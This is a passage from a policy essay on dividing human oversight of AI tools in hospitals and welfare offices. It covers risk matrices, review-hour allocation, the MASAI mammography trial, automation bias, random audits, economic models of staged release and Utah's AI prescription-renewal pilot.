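Most schemes require a new assessment when a system changes. OMB also requires one when a change in the context in which an agency uses the system makes earlier evaluations misleading. RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that IMDRF, in its newest document, reminds manufacturers to reconsider the risk as they update their software.

People often change how they use software without a clear date to mark the change, as there would be for a new version. Suppose nurses check every patient every four hours and treat the ward alert as an extra precaution. After a quiet year, the night shift starts to skip patients with low scores. The software and its approved purpose are the same, but a low score now affects which patients go unchecked. A missed case is more dangerous because the nurse who might have noticed it no longer visits. The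 hospital could detect this by tracking how often nurses visit low-scoring patients, and reassess the alert if visits fell sharply.

OMB exempts pilot projects from its minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and a senior official has approved them. The exemption makes it easier to try a system on a few people, but an agency that keeps extending a successful pilot could end up using the system routinely without the safeguards.

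### When a risk matrix ranks risks wrongly

Some organisations also consider likelihood by using a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks into categories by how often they occur and how severe they are. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably receive the highest rating for frequency. But a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Over a week, the first leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second. The example assumes that the damage depends on the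 total spilled. If the ground can absorb an ounce at a time but not ten pounds, the matrix may rank the leaks correctly.

More generally, Cox found that risk matrices can be very useful when frequent problems also tend to be severe. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, he warns that they can be "worse than useless" when the frequent problems are mild and the severe ones rare, a pattern he thinks may be common.

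Suppose a hospital uses a risk matrix that classes a fault as likely if its chance is above 50 per cent, and as severe if it would add more than 50 days to patients' hospital stays. One fault has a 40 per cent chance of adding 35 days, which is neither likely nor severe, so the matrix rates it low. Another has a 10 per cent chance of adding 65 days, which is severe, so the matrix rates it medium. The expected number of extra days is 14 for the first fault and 6.5 for the second, so a manager who followed the matrix would deal with the smaller risk first.

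Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested the warning on infections from blood transfusions, where the more frequent infections were less severe. They confirmed that a risk matrix could mislead, but found the problem was limited in practice. They recommended using matrices with care rather than abandoning them.

The IMDRF matrix avoids Cox's exact problem because likelihood is not one of its axes, but for the same reason nobody can use it to compare the total harm from two products. Suppose a hospital uses a category III tool 2,000 times a year, and it harms one patient in 1,000. The hospital also uses a category II tool 500,000 times a year, and it harms one patient in 10,000. The category III tool harms two patients a year and the category II tool harms 50. The categories are still reasonable as minimum standards for each product before release, when nobody has these numbers. Once the hospital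 has them, it should use them to decide which tool to fix first.

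## Dividing oversight among the tiers

Placing a decision in a high tier establishes that its errors are serious, but not that more checking would prevent them. An organisation with a fixed number of review hours also needs to know how often errors occur, how many of them a reviewer would notice and how long each review takes:

harm averted per hour = error rate × chance that review catches the error × severity × reviews per hour

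In a hypothetical example, a regional authority runs both a hospital and a welfare office. Its reviewers can check the cases of patients the ward alert scored low, or decisions to stop a benefit. On its severity scale, a trivial error counts as 1.

| | Low scores from the ward alert (life-critical) | Benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance that review catches the error | 20% | 60% |
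| Severity | 1,000 | 20 |
| Reviews per hour | 6 | 12 |
| Harm averted per hour | 1.2 | 7.2 |

An hour of review prevents six times as much harm at the welfare office as on the ward, although an official who looked only at severity would give the ward 50 times the priority. The reviewer at the welfare office catches a mistake about every three hours, while the one on the ward meets an error every 167 hours and misses four out of five.

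The authority should not spend all its hours on benefits, because sensible reviewers start with the most doubtful claims and find fewer mistakes in later hours. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent in the claims they review in the first 40 hours of the week, 2 per cent in the next 30 hours and 0.5 per cent after that. The harm averted per hour then falls from 7.2 to 2.9 and then to 0.7, which is less than the 1.2 averted per hour on the ward. With 100 hours a week, the authority should spend 70 on benefits and 30 on the ward. If returns fell smoothly in both places, it would move hours until the last hour in each place prevented the same amount of harm. In practice, the authority would divide a budget rather than hours, because clerks cannot examine patients. If a nurse's hour costs more than a clerk's, it should compare the harm averted per pound.

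### A minimum for life-critical cases

There is still a good case for guaranteeing the ward some hours whatever the calculation gives, because estimates of rare errors are unreliable and a low one may reflect poor checking. If reviewers examine 1,000 low scores and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), even if they never miss an error. If they catch only a fifth of errors, it could be 1.5 per cent, and an hour on the ward would then avert 18 units of harm instead of 1.2. The fact that death is irreversible doesn't add to the case, because the severity score should already reflect it.

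A software update could also raise the error rate overnight, and an authority that had withdrawn its reviewers would be slow to notice. But a guaranteed minimum should not excuse ineffective reviews. If better methods raised the catch rate on the ward from 20 to 60 per cent, each hour would avert 3.6 units, and the ward should receive review hours before all but the most doubtful benefit claims.

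### MASAI

A large Swedish trial called MASAI tested the use of an opaque score to divide radiologists' time. European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial program whose code is not public (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

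The Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total. If the software failed to process an examination, it got the usual two readers, so a software failure led to more checking.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
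| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 in the other group.

The lighter reading could still let dangerous cancers through even if screening detected more cancers overall, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers. These are cancers that screening does not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that the rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. They aimed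 to show that the AI-supported procedure was no more than 20 per cent worse, and it narrowly met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12 per cent reduction as an established benefit, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial shows that the procedure works as a whole, but it did not test the rule for assigning readers separately. The radiologists also saw the scores, and for examinations that scored 8 or more, they could display marks on suspicious areas after their own first look. These marks probably helped them find some of the extra cancers. To isolate the effect of the rule, researchers would need a group in which the score decided the number of readers but the radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

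No one knows yet whether the procedure saves lives. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis is a reasonable worry because 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, although the number of lowest-grade cancers that had not yet become invasive did not increase. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, also notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

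The rule also gives only one reader to many of the cancers that screening misses. A retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI assigned 87 per cent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45 per cent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent and left the second almost unchanged. The upgrade therefore directs second readers more reliably to cancers that radiologists already find. It may be impossible to flag many more interval cancers, since some are too small to see or have not yet developed at the time of the scan.

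### Referring uncertain cases

In MASAI, the scans that looked most dangerous got extra attention. A developer can instead refer the least certain cases, by setting a threshold for the probability that the model assigns to its answer and sending every case below it to a person. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a version with two thresholds. The software handled the scans that it classified as normal with high confidence. A radiologist read all the others without seeing the software's classification, and a safety net flagged those that the software had confidently classified as suspicious.

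Sending only the uncertain cases to reviewers saves work if most of the errors are in those cases. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions and refers the 1,000 it is least sure about, which contain 300 of the errors. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of those will correct 180 errors by checking a tenth of the cases. If a hidden fault then adds 200 errors that the system makes with high confidence, the reviewers will see none of them and their records will not change.

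A model can be confidently wrong when its training data consistently support a false conclusion. For example, nothing in the pneumonia records would have led a model trained on them to rate asthma patients as uncertain cases. Similarly, the mammography simulation included only cancers that screening had found and scans that later proved normal, so it can't show how the software would have handled the cancers that radiologists missed.

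The confidence figure can also depend heavily on how the model is set up. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used eight set-ups of one language model, GPT-4o, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. The set-ups differed in, for example, the wording of the instructions and whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, judged against human coders' labels. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. With the set-up that flagged 0.9 per cent, reviewers would see about 11 of the 1,200 answers, although the model got more than 350 wrong.

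Part of this variation arose because, in some of Yorke's set-ups, the software recorded the score before the model had reached its final answer. A careful developer could avoid that mistake, but an official who knew only that the office reviewed "low-confidence cases" would not know if a developer had made it.

Comparing several answers also misses some errors. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. If the office had accepted every unanimous answer, about a fifth of those answers would have been wrong by the coders' standard. Different models might share fewer mistakes than eight set-ups of the same model.

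### The cost of checking

Some writers argued in 2026 that the cost of checking limits the use of AI more than the error rate does. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial paperwork, with three setups for each tool. Of the 72 combinations, 57 processed at least one document without a mistake, roughly what a buyer sees at a demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard for daily use, which required at least 99 per cent accuracy, consistent answers, genuine citations and a confidence figure that separated right answers from wrong ones.

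Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors below 1 per cent.

| How the tool worked | Accuracy | Output a person must check | Combinations that stayed within the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Also cited sources and stated its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also rechecked its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

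Tools with citations and confidence figures halved the checking, even though they were slightly less accurate, because a reviewer who can't tell which answers are doubtful has to read them all. This is a practical argument for this kind of transparency.

How much this matters depends on the task:

time saved per case = time to do the work by hand − share checked × time to check

If a clerk needs 30 minutes to copy figures from a document and three minutes to check the software's copy, checking every document saves 27 minutes per document, and checking half of them saves an average of 28.5. If judging a complicated case takes 30 minutes and checking the software's judgement takes 25, checking every case saves only five minutes per case, and checking half saves an average of 17.5. Selective review therefore helps most in work that calls for judgement, but confidence figures may be least useful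 there. When the tools summarised long documents, their confidence figures were hardly better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.52).

However, the claim that checking matters more than errors is too strong. Ahuja acknowledges that inaccuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 cases in which a combination passed the demonstration but failed the stricter standard. A tool that made errors in only 0.5 per cent of its output would stay below a 1 per cent limit without any checking. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, most of its documents were artificial, and its standard for daily use reflects one practitioner's view.

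Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use an economic model to argue that computing power keeps making automated work cheaper, while checking it takes human time, which does not get cheaper in the same way. They expect this gap to widen and competition to push companies to release unchecked work. Automation may also remove the junior jobs in which future checkers would have learned to recognise mistakes. These predictions are theoretical, but if they are right, requiring a person to review every output will often produce hurried approvals rather than safety or delay.

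### How often reviewers miss a machine's errors

Experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers miss many errors in the work they check, whereas Ahuja's calculation assumes that they catch them all. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

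A missing warning can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study, ten British screening readers found a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that an AI had failed to mark when they worked without the AI, but only 39 per cent when they used it. This is the error to worry about in a system like MASAI's, where only one person reads a mammogram that gets a low score.

Both studies were small and included far more AI errors than a screening programme would encounter, so Sánchez treats them as warnings rather than estimates of what happens in practice. MASAI found more cancers overall, even though its radiologists could presumably be misled in the same way. But the two studies make the pessimistic assumption of a 20 per cent catch rate seem more plausible.

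Experience seems to protect doctors from wrong AI advice more than instruction does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for 84 per cent of breast imaging cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 67 per cent when it was wrong. Most of the harm from wrong estimates was to residents early in their training. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice misled doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

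According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for the formula at the start of this section, because the cases that take longest to check may also have the lowest catch rate.

Reviewers may also lose skill. Sánchez cites a study of 19 Polish endoscopists whose clinics introduced AI. When working without it, they found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after and had no control group, so a change in patients could explain the drop. A clinic could guard against loss of skill by having staff do some cases without AI.

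### Random audits and outcome monitoring

One response to this evidence is to have people check the system as a whole instead of approving every case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop", who reviews overall performance. It recommends combining these roles according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that involves large sums or vulnerable people.

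*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies a similar division to software that transcribes and scores job interviews. If the transcription makes more errors for certain applicants, an interviewer can ignore a bad score and assess the person independently. Staff who watch the whole system are more likely to notice the pattern and can stop the scoring for everyone.

A random audit lets an office find errors that the software makes with high confidence. Suppose the welfare office makes 20,000 confident decisions a month and has staff redo 400 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the software's answer. At 12 decisions an hour, this takes 33 hours, compared with almost 1,700 for checking everything. If a fault raises the error rate from 2 to 6 per cent, and staff recognise the errors, the number they find will rise from about eight to about 24, which is enough for the office to notice the fault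 within a month. The office would still have to find the cause and reopen the other decisions, or more than 1,000 claimants would remain wrongly without money.

The auditors also have to keep their definition of an error constant over time. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes written by three AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the record. The share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28 to 97 per cent when only the review standard changed. An office that tightened its standard halfway through the year could mistake the resulting rise in flagged errors for a sign that the system was failing.

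Random audits work much less well for rare, life-critical errors. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 low scores would take 167 hours to review and would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors at all. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related limit on checking whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The unavoidable uncertainty in the estimate is proportional to

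(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

where ε is the error rate, m is the number of cases with known answers, and L measures how sharply the mismatch can change from one confidence level to the next. To keep this uncertainty at the same fraction of the error rate, auditors need 100 times as many cases when errors become ten times rarer. If they can choose which cases to test, they need only about ten times as many. Asking another model to judge the answers does not get round the problem, because no method that lacks known answers can guarantee a useful estimate.

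Monitoring outcomes reveals the right answers, but often late. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval-cancer result in January 2026. On a hospital ward, outcomes are known within days, and staff can use them to choose which cases to audit. In a month with 1,000 admissions, about 20 patients will deteriorate. If the alert misses one of them, a reviewer who reads those 20 patients' records will find the missed case in little more than three hours. The reviewer will also spot it far more easily than someone checking 1,000 low scores before anything has gone wrong. The review comes too late to help that patient, so nurses still have to make their rounds.

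## Waiting, or releasing in stages: where knowledge of errors comes from

An organisation can find errors through audits and outcome reviews only after it has begun to use a system. If it waits, it has to learn about errors in some other way, such as laboratory tests. Economists who have modelled the timing of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions about waiting, mainly because they assume different things about how people find out that a technology does harm.

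### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors that have switched try to switch back, but some can't. Schools, for example, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

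Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. People learn this at the same speed whether the whole economy uses the technology or nobody does. A sector should switch once

gain this year from the new technology > chance that a disaster is coming × chance that it would strike this year × chance that the sector could not switch back × lasting loss

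Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage therefore adopt the new technology first, and the most dangerous uses come last. In a worked example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, an average of 20 years before it strikes, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points above the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points above. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

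These periods are long because learning in the example is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen only from 20 to about 8 per cent. A hospital finds out within days whether a patient has deteriorated, so the 40 years are not a guide to how long it should delay a ward alert. The inequality is more useful. If every sector could switch back, the third chance would be zero, and there would be no reason to delay a technology that was already more productive.

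### Learning that comes with use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm by using the technology, much as RAND assumed that self-driving cars improve mainly on the road. His model has two periods. In the first, a planner decides how widely to release a technology that may be harmful. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the period equals the share of possible users who have it, so releasing it to a tenth of them gives a one in ten chance of finding out. The planner then decides how widely it will be used in the second period.

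Suppose that in each of two periods, a sound ward alert would prevent 10 deaths across a group of hospitals, while a faulty one would cause 20. The table shows the best release in the first period if deaths in both periods count equally. The figures come from Gans's payoff formulas rather than his printed results, because two of the results in his January 2024 draft do not follow from the formulas.

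| Chance that the alert is faulty | Nobody can learn anything | Use reveals the fault, and hospitals can withdraw the alert | Use reveals the fault, but hospitals cannot withdraw the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All wards | All wards | All wards |
| 25% | All wards | All wards | 75% of wards |
| 35% | No wards | All wards | 46% of wards |
| 45% | No wards | All wards | No wards |
| 60% | No wards | No wards | No wards |

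At a 35 per cent chance of a fault, releasing the alert everywhere would lose an expected half a life in the first period (0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 20 = −0.5). But by the second period the hospitals would know whether it was faulty and would keep it only if it was sound, saving an expected 6.5 lives. Learning makes the release worthwhile despite the initial expected loss. If the hospitals could not withdraw a faulty alert, they would do best to release it on just under half of the wards.

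Gans also tries the other assumption in his model, calling it "lab learning". If the planner cannot reverse a release, there is again a case for holding back a promising technology. If the planner can reverse it, lab learning gives no reason to change the first release in either direction. The two papers therefore differ less in their economics than in whether they assume people can discover the harm without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn.

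Hospitals can use a faulty system for years, as they did with Epic's sepsis model, if nobody compares its warnings with what happened to the patients. Gans is therefore too optimistic in assuming that a full release exposes any fault.

### Limits on speed

A company often learns about its product's faults before the regulator does, and it has more to gain from the product's success. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a regulator should do when learning comes from both use and the passage of time, and the regulator does not know how much the company has learned. They propose a limit on how widely the company may release the product by each date, which the regulator revises as it learns more. The company may release the product more slowly without penalty. They prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case.

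A company that is more eager than society to expand will stop early only if it has learned something discouraging, so society gains by letting it stop. Its wish to expand faster is much weaker evidence of what it has learned, because it might want to do so even if the product were too risky for everyone else. The proof assumes that the company is always more eager than society and that nobody can reverse an expansion. It doesn't give a figure for the cap, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to public debate.

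*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows why a tax on risky development is not enough by itself. As long as nothing terrible happens, the company becomes slightly more confident and continues past the point where society would want it to stop. A firm cap prevents this. The regulator should move the cap only when its own view of the danger changes, so it needs enough expertise to form that view without relying on the company.

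### When to wait and when to release a little

A hospital or regulator can use these results by asking whether it could find the fault through study before release and whether it could reverse the release.

| | Release is easy to reverse | Release is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Study can reveal the fault | Do the study, but a promising system need not always wait for it | Wait for the study |
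| Only use can reveal the fault | Release to a limited group and measure the results | Release to very few people, or refuse |

Waiting is worth most when errors can be found before release and the release would be hard to reverse. Limited release is worth most when errors appear only in use and the system is easy to withdraw. The fault in Epic's sepsis model was of the kind that can be found before release, because researchers exposed it using hospital records. If night nurses stop visiting patients with low scores, that problem appears only in use, since the habit can't form until they have the scores. Hospitals can easily switch off the alert, but a welfare office that has dismissed its caseworkers might need a year to return to manual decisions.

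In Gans's model, a reversible release should be as wide as possible, but there are two reasons to limit it. First, switching off a faulty alert does not undo the harm it has already done to patients. Second, the model overstates how much can be learned from extra users. If a fault harms one patient in 100, a release to 300 patients has a 95 per cent chance of showing the fault at least once, and adding another 300 patients raises that chance by less than five percentage points.

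Tewari (2026) finds in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* that a small pilot release is more profitable for a company than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

### Ways to release in stages

Staged release means giving a system to a limited number of users or cases and widening its use only when specified evidence has come in. Before the first stage, a hospital can test the alert on its past records without delaying anything. With 1,000 admissions a month, the hospital would have records of about 240 patients who deteriorated in the past year. It could use them to estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share of such cases the alert catches.

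Running the system silently beside existing care for a month adds data on only about 20 deteriorating patients. It mainly shows whether the live system receives each reading in time, because old records can include readings that staff entered hours late. Neither the silent run nor a test on old records can show whether nurses respond well to the alert, since no nurse sees it.

A pilot on two of the ten wards can show that, but it would take a long time to show whether the alert saves lives. The hospital would need about 19 months of admissions to the two wards, with the other eight for comparison, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths as large as the one in the CONCERN trial. A small pilot is better at revealing ignored alerts, confusing screens and neglected patients.

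In a regulatory sandbox, an authority relaxes some rules for a limited time while it supervises a trial. According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman use the term more broadly, for a policy that lets low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely while high-damage ones wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving companies alone. The policy resembles a system of tiers, each with its own release date.

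The FDA can also authorise changes to a medical device in advance. The developer includes a predetermined change control plan in its application, listing the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The vendor of the ward alert could, for example, plan to retrain it every six months, provided each version catches at least as many cases as the last. Patients would then benefit sooner from what the vendor learns. But the plan covers only changes the developer foresaw, so it would not help if use revealed a fault that required a new design.

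### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a sandbox pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) describes the procedure. A patient proves her identity, names the drug and answers questions about side effects and changes in her health. The software checks the earlier prescription and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

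The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections, and Medical Economics (2026) adds that it also excludes drugs that require regular laboratory tests. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose.

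Delay can do harm here too. Doctronic points out that someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. The American College of Physicians objects that a refill request can be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

#### How many cases doctors check

Accounts of the stages differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 checks for each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

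The pilot has moved more slowly than its makers hoped. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In October, according to Origo, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

#### Results so far

Utah has published results for the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they come to roughly the following.

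| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Software recommended renewal, and only a second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Software recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Software passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was right | 193 |
| Software passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97 per cent. The higher figure is biased in the software's favour because a second doctor looked at a recommendation only when the first had questioned it, so the second opinion could only raise the rate of agreement. A fairer check would also send a sample of the approved renewals to a second doctor.

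The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The physicians judged each renewal from information the software had gathered, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing. The state has since begun an independent review, which would be more informative if its doctors questioned some of the patients themselves.

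About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The worst disagreements between doctors and the software carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses by trying to trick the software, which is a way to learn about faults without exposing patients to them.

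The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped anyone, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but Utah could remove doctors from the process before it knows whether patients miss fewer doses, and even a small risk is hard to justify if patients turn out not to benefit.

### What 250 cases can prove

Suppose doctors check n renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is r and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore

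r = 3 / n

| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A clean record in 250 cases cannot rule out a serious error rate as high as 1.2 per cent, which would lead to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals, though the actual rate may be much lower. One serious error among the 250 would raise the upper bound to about 1.9 per cent.

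How much the doctors' checks can reveal depends on which account of Utah's stages is right. If they check 250 renewals in each class of drug, the bound of 1.2 per cent applies to each class. If they check 250 patients in all, they may see only one or two cases for each of the 190 drugs, and a fault in how the software handles one drug could easily go unnoticed. As with reviews of the ward alert, the true error rate could be higher if the doctors miss some errors.

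A small pilot is likely to reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault harms one patient in 50, a pilot of 250 cases has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one patient harmed. If it harms one in 1,000, the chance is only 22 per cent. Checking a tenth of later renewals helps, but the software would have to handle 300,000 cases before reviewers had seen 30,000.

Doctors already know about many rare dangers, so testers can check for them without waiting for them to appear in a pilot. They could give the software thousands of invented patients, including pregnant women who take a blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus, and count how often it recommends renewal. This could cover more such cases in a day than might appear in a year of a pilot. It would not reveal dangers the testers had not imagined, such as a misleading question that leads patients to leave out a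 symptom. To find those, the state still needs real cases and a way to learn what happened to the patients.

### Who bears the early risk

The first users of a system bear the most risk, while later users get most of the benefit of what is learned from early use. Utah reduces the risk to early users by having doctors approve the early renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) also requires the company to tell patients, before the software handles a request, that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state. A patient deciding whether to take part would also want to know how many renewals doctors had checked for her drug.

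Consent means less when someone has no doctor nearby, and a welfare claimant usually can't choose the procedure. If a welfare office tested software that decides when to stop benefits, it could keep paying each claimant until a caseworker confirmed the decision. The office would then pay for the software's early mistakes, and claimants would not lose their rent money.

Who supervises a pilot also affects how well it protects the first users. Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee Utah's pilot is a doctor, and that members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven of them asked the state to stop it. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

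The state's next pilot began differently, with the company meeting the medical board before the state approved the pilot. The company, Nolla Health, makes software that prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10 per cent each month. Even if the first 100 contain no errors, the error rate could still be 3 per cent, but that is easier to accept when the usual harm is red or peeling skin.

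### Pilots that never end

Successful pilots tend to expand. In the commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add injected drugs once it has shown the system is safe, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the software to approve more renewals.

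Such changes can make earlier evidence out of date. If Doctronic adjusted the software to approve the 87 requests in 1,000 that doctors thought it had treated too cautiously, the software might also start approving some of the 193 it had been right to hold back. A clean record under the old setting would not rule this out, so the state should require a new set of checked cases after each important change.

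HealthDay reports that two companies in Utah's newest group of pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human checks. One of them, August AI, will also handle refills, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Requiring written approval is safer than a rule that removes the doctors automatically after a fixed number of cases. In line with Koh and Sanguanmoo's work, regulators should grant approval because their own evidence has improved. Reports from a company's own physicians are a weak substitute for that evidence.

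Utah's sandbox agreements last between one and three years, so somebody has to decide whether each pilot continues. By then, withdrawing the software may be harder. If clinics have stopped handling renewals because patients use the software, the state cannot withdraw it without leaving people short of medicine. To keep withdrawal possible, the state could require clinics to keep renewing some prescriptions themselves throughout the pilot. Before the first renewal, it could also publish the error rate at which it would stop the pilot.

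## General-purpose models, whose uses are not known at release

A regulator can place a ward alert in a tier because the vendor can state the alert's purpose. This does not work for a general-purpose model, which people use for whatever they like. The same model may change the settings on a company's servers, draft a manager's email, where a mistake wastes a minute, or tell a man whether his chest pain is serious, where a mistake can kill him.

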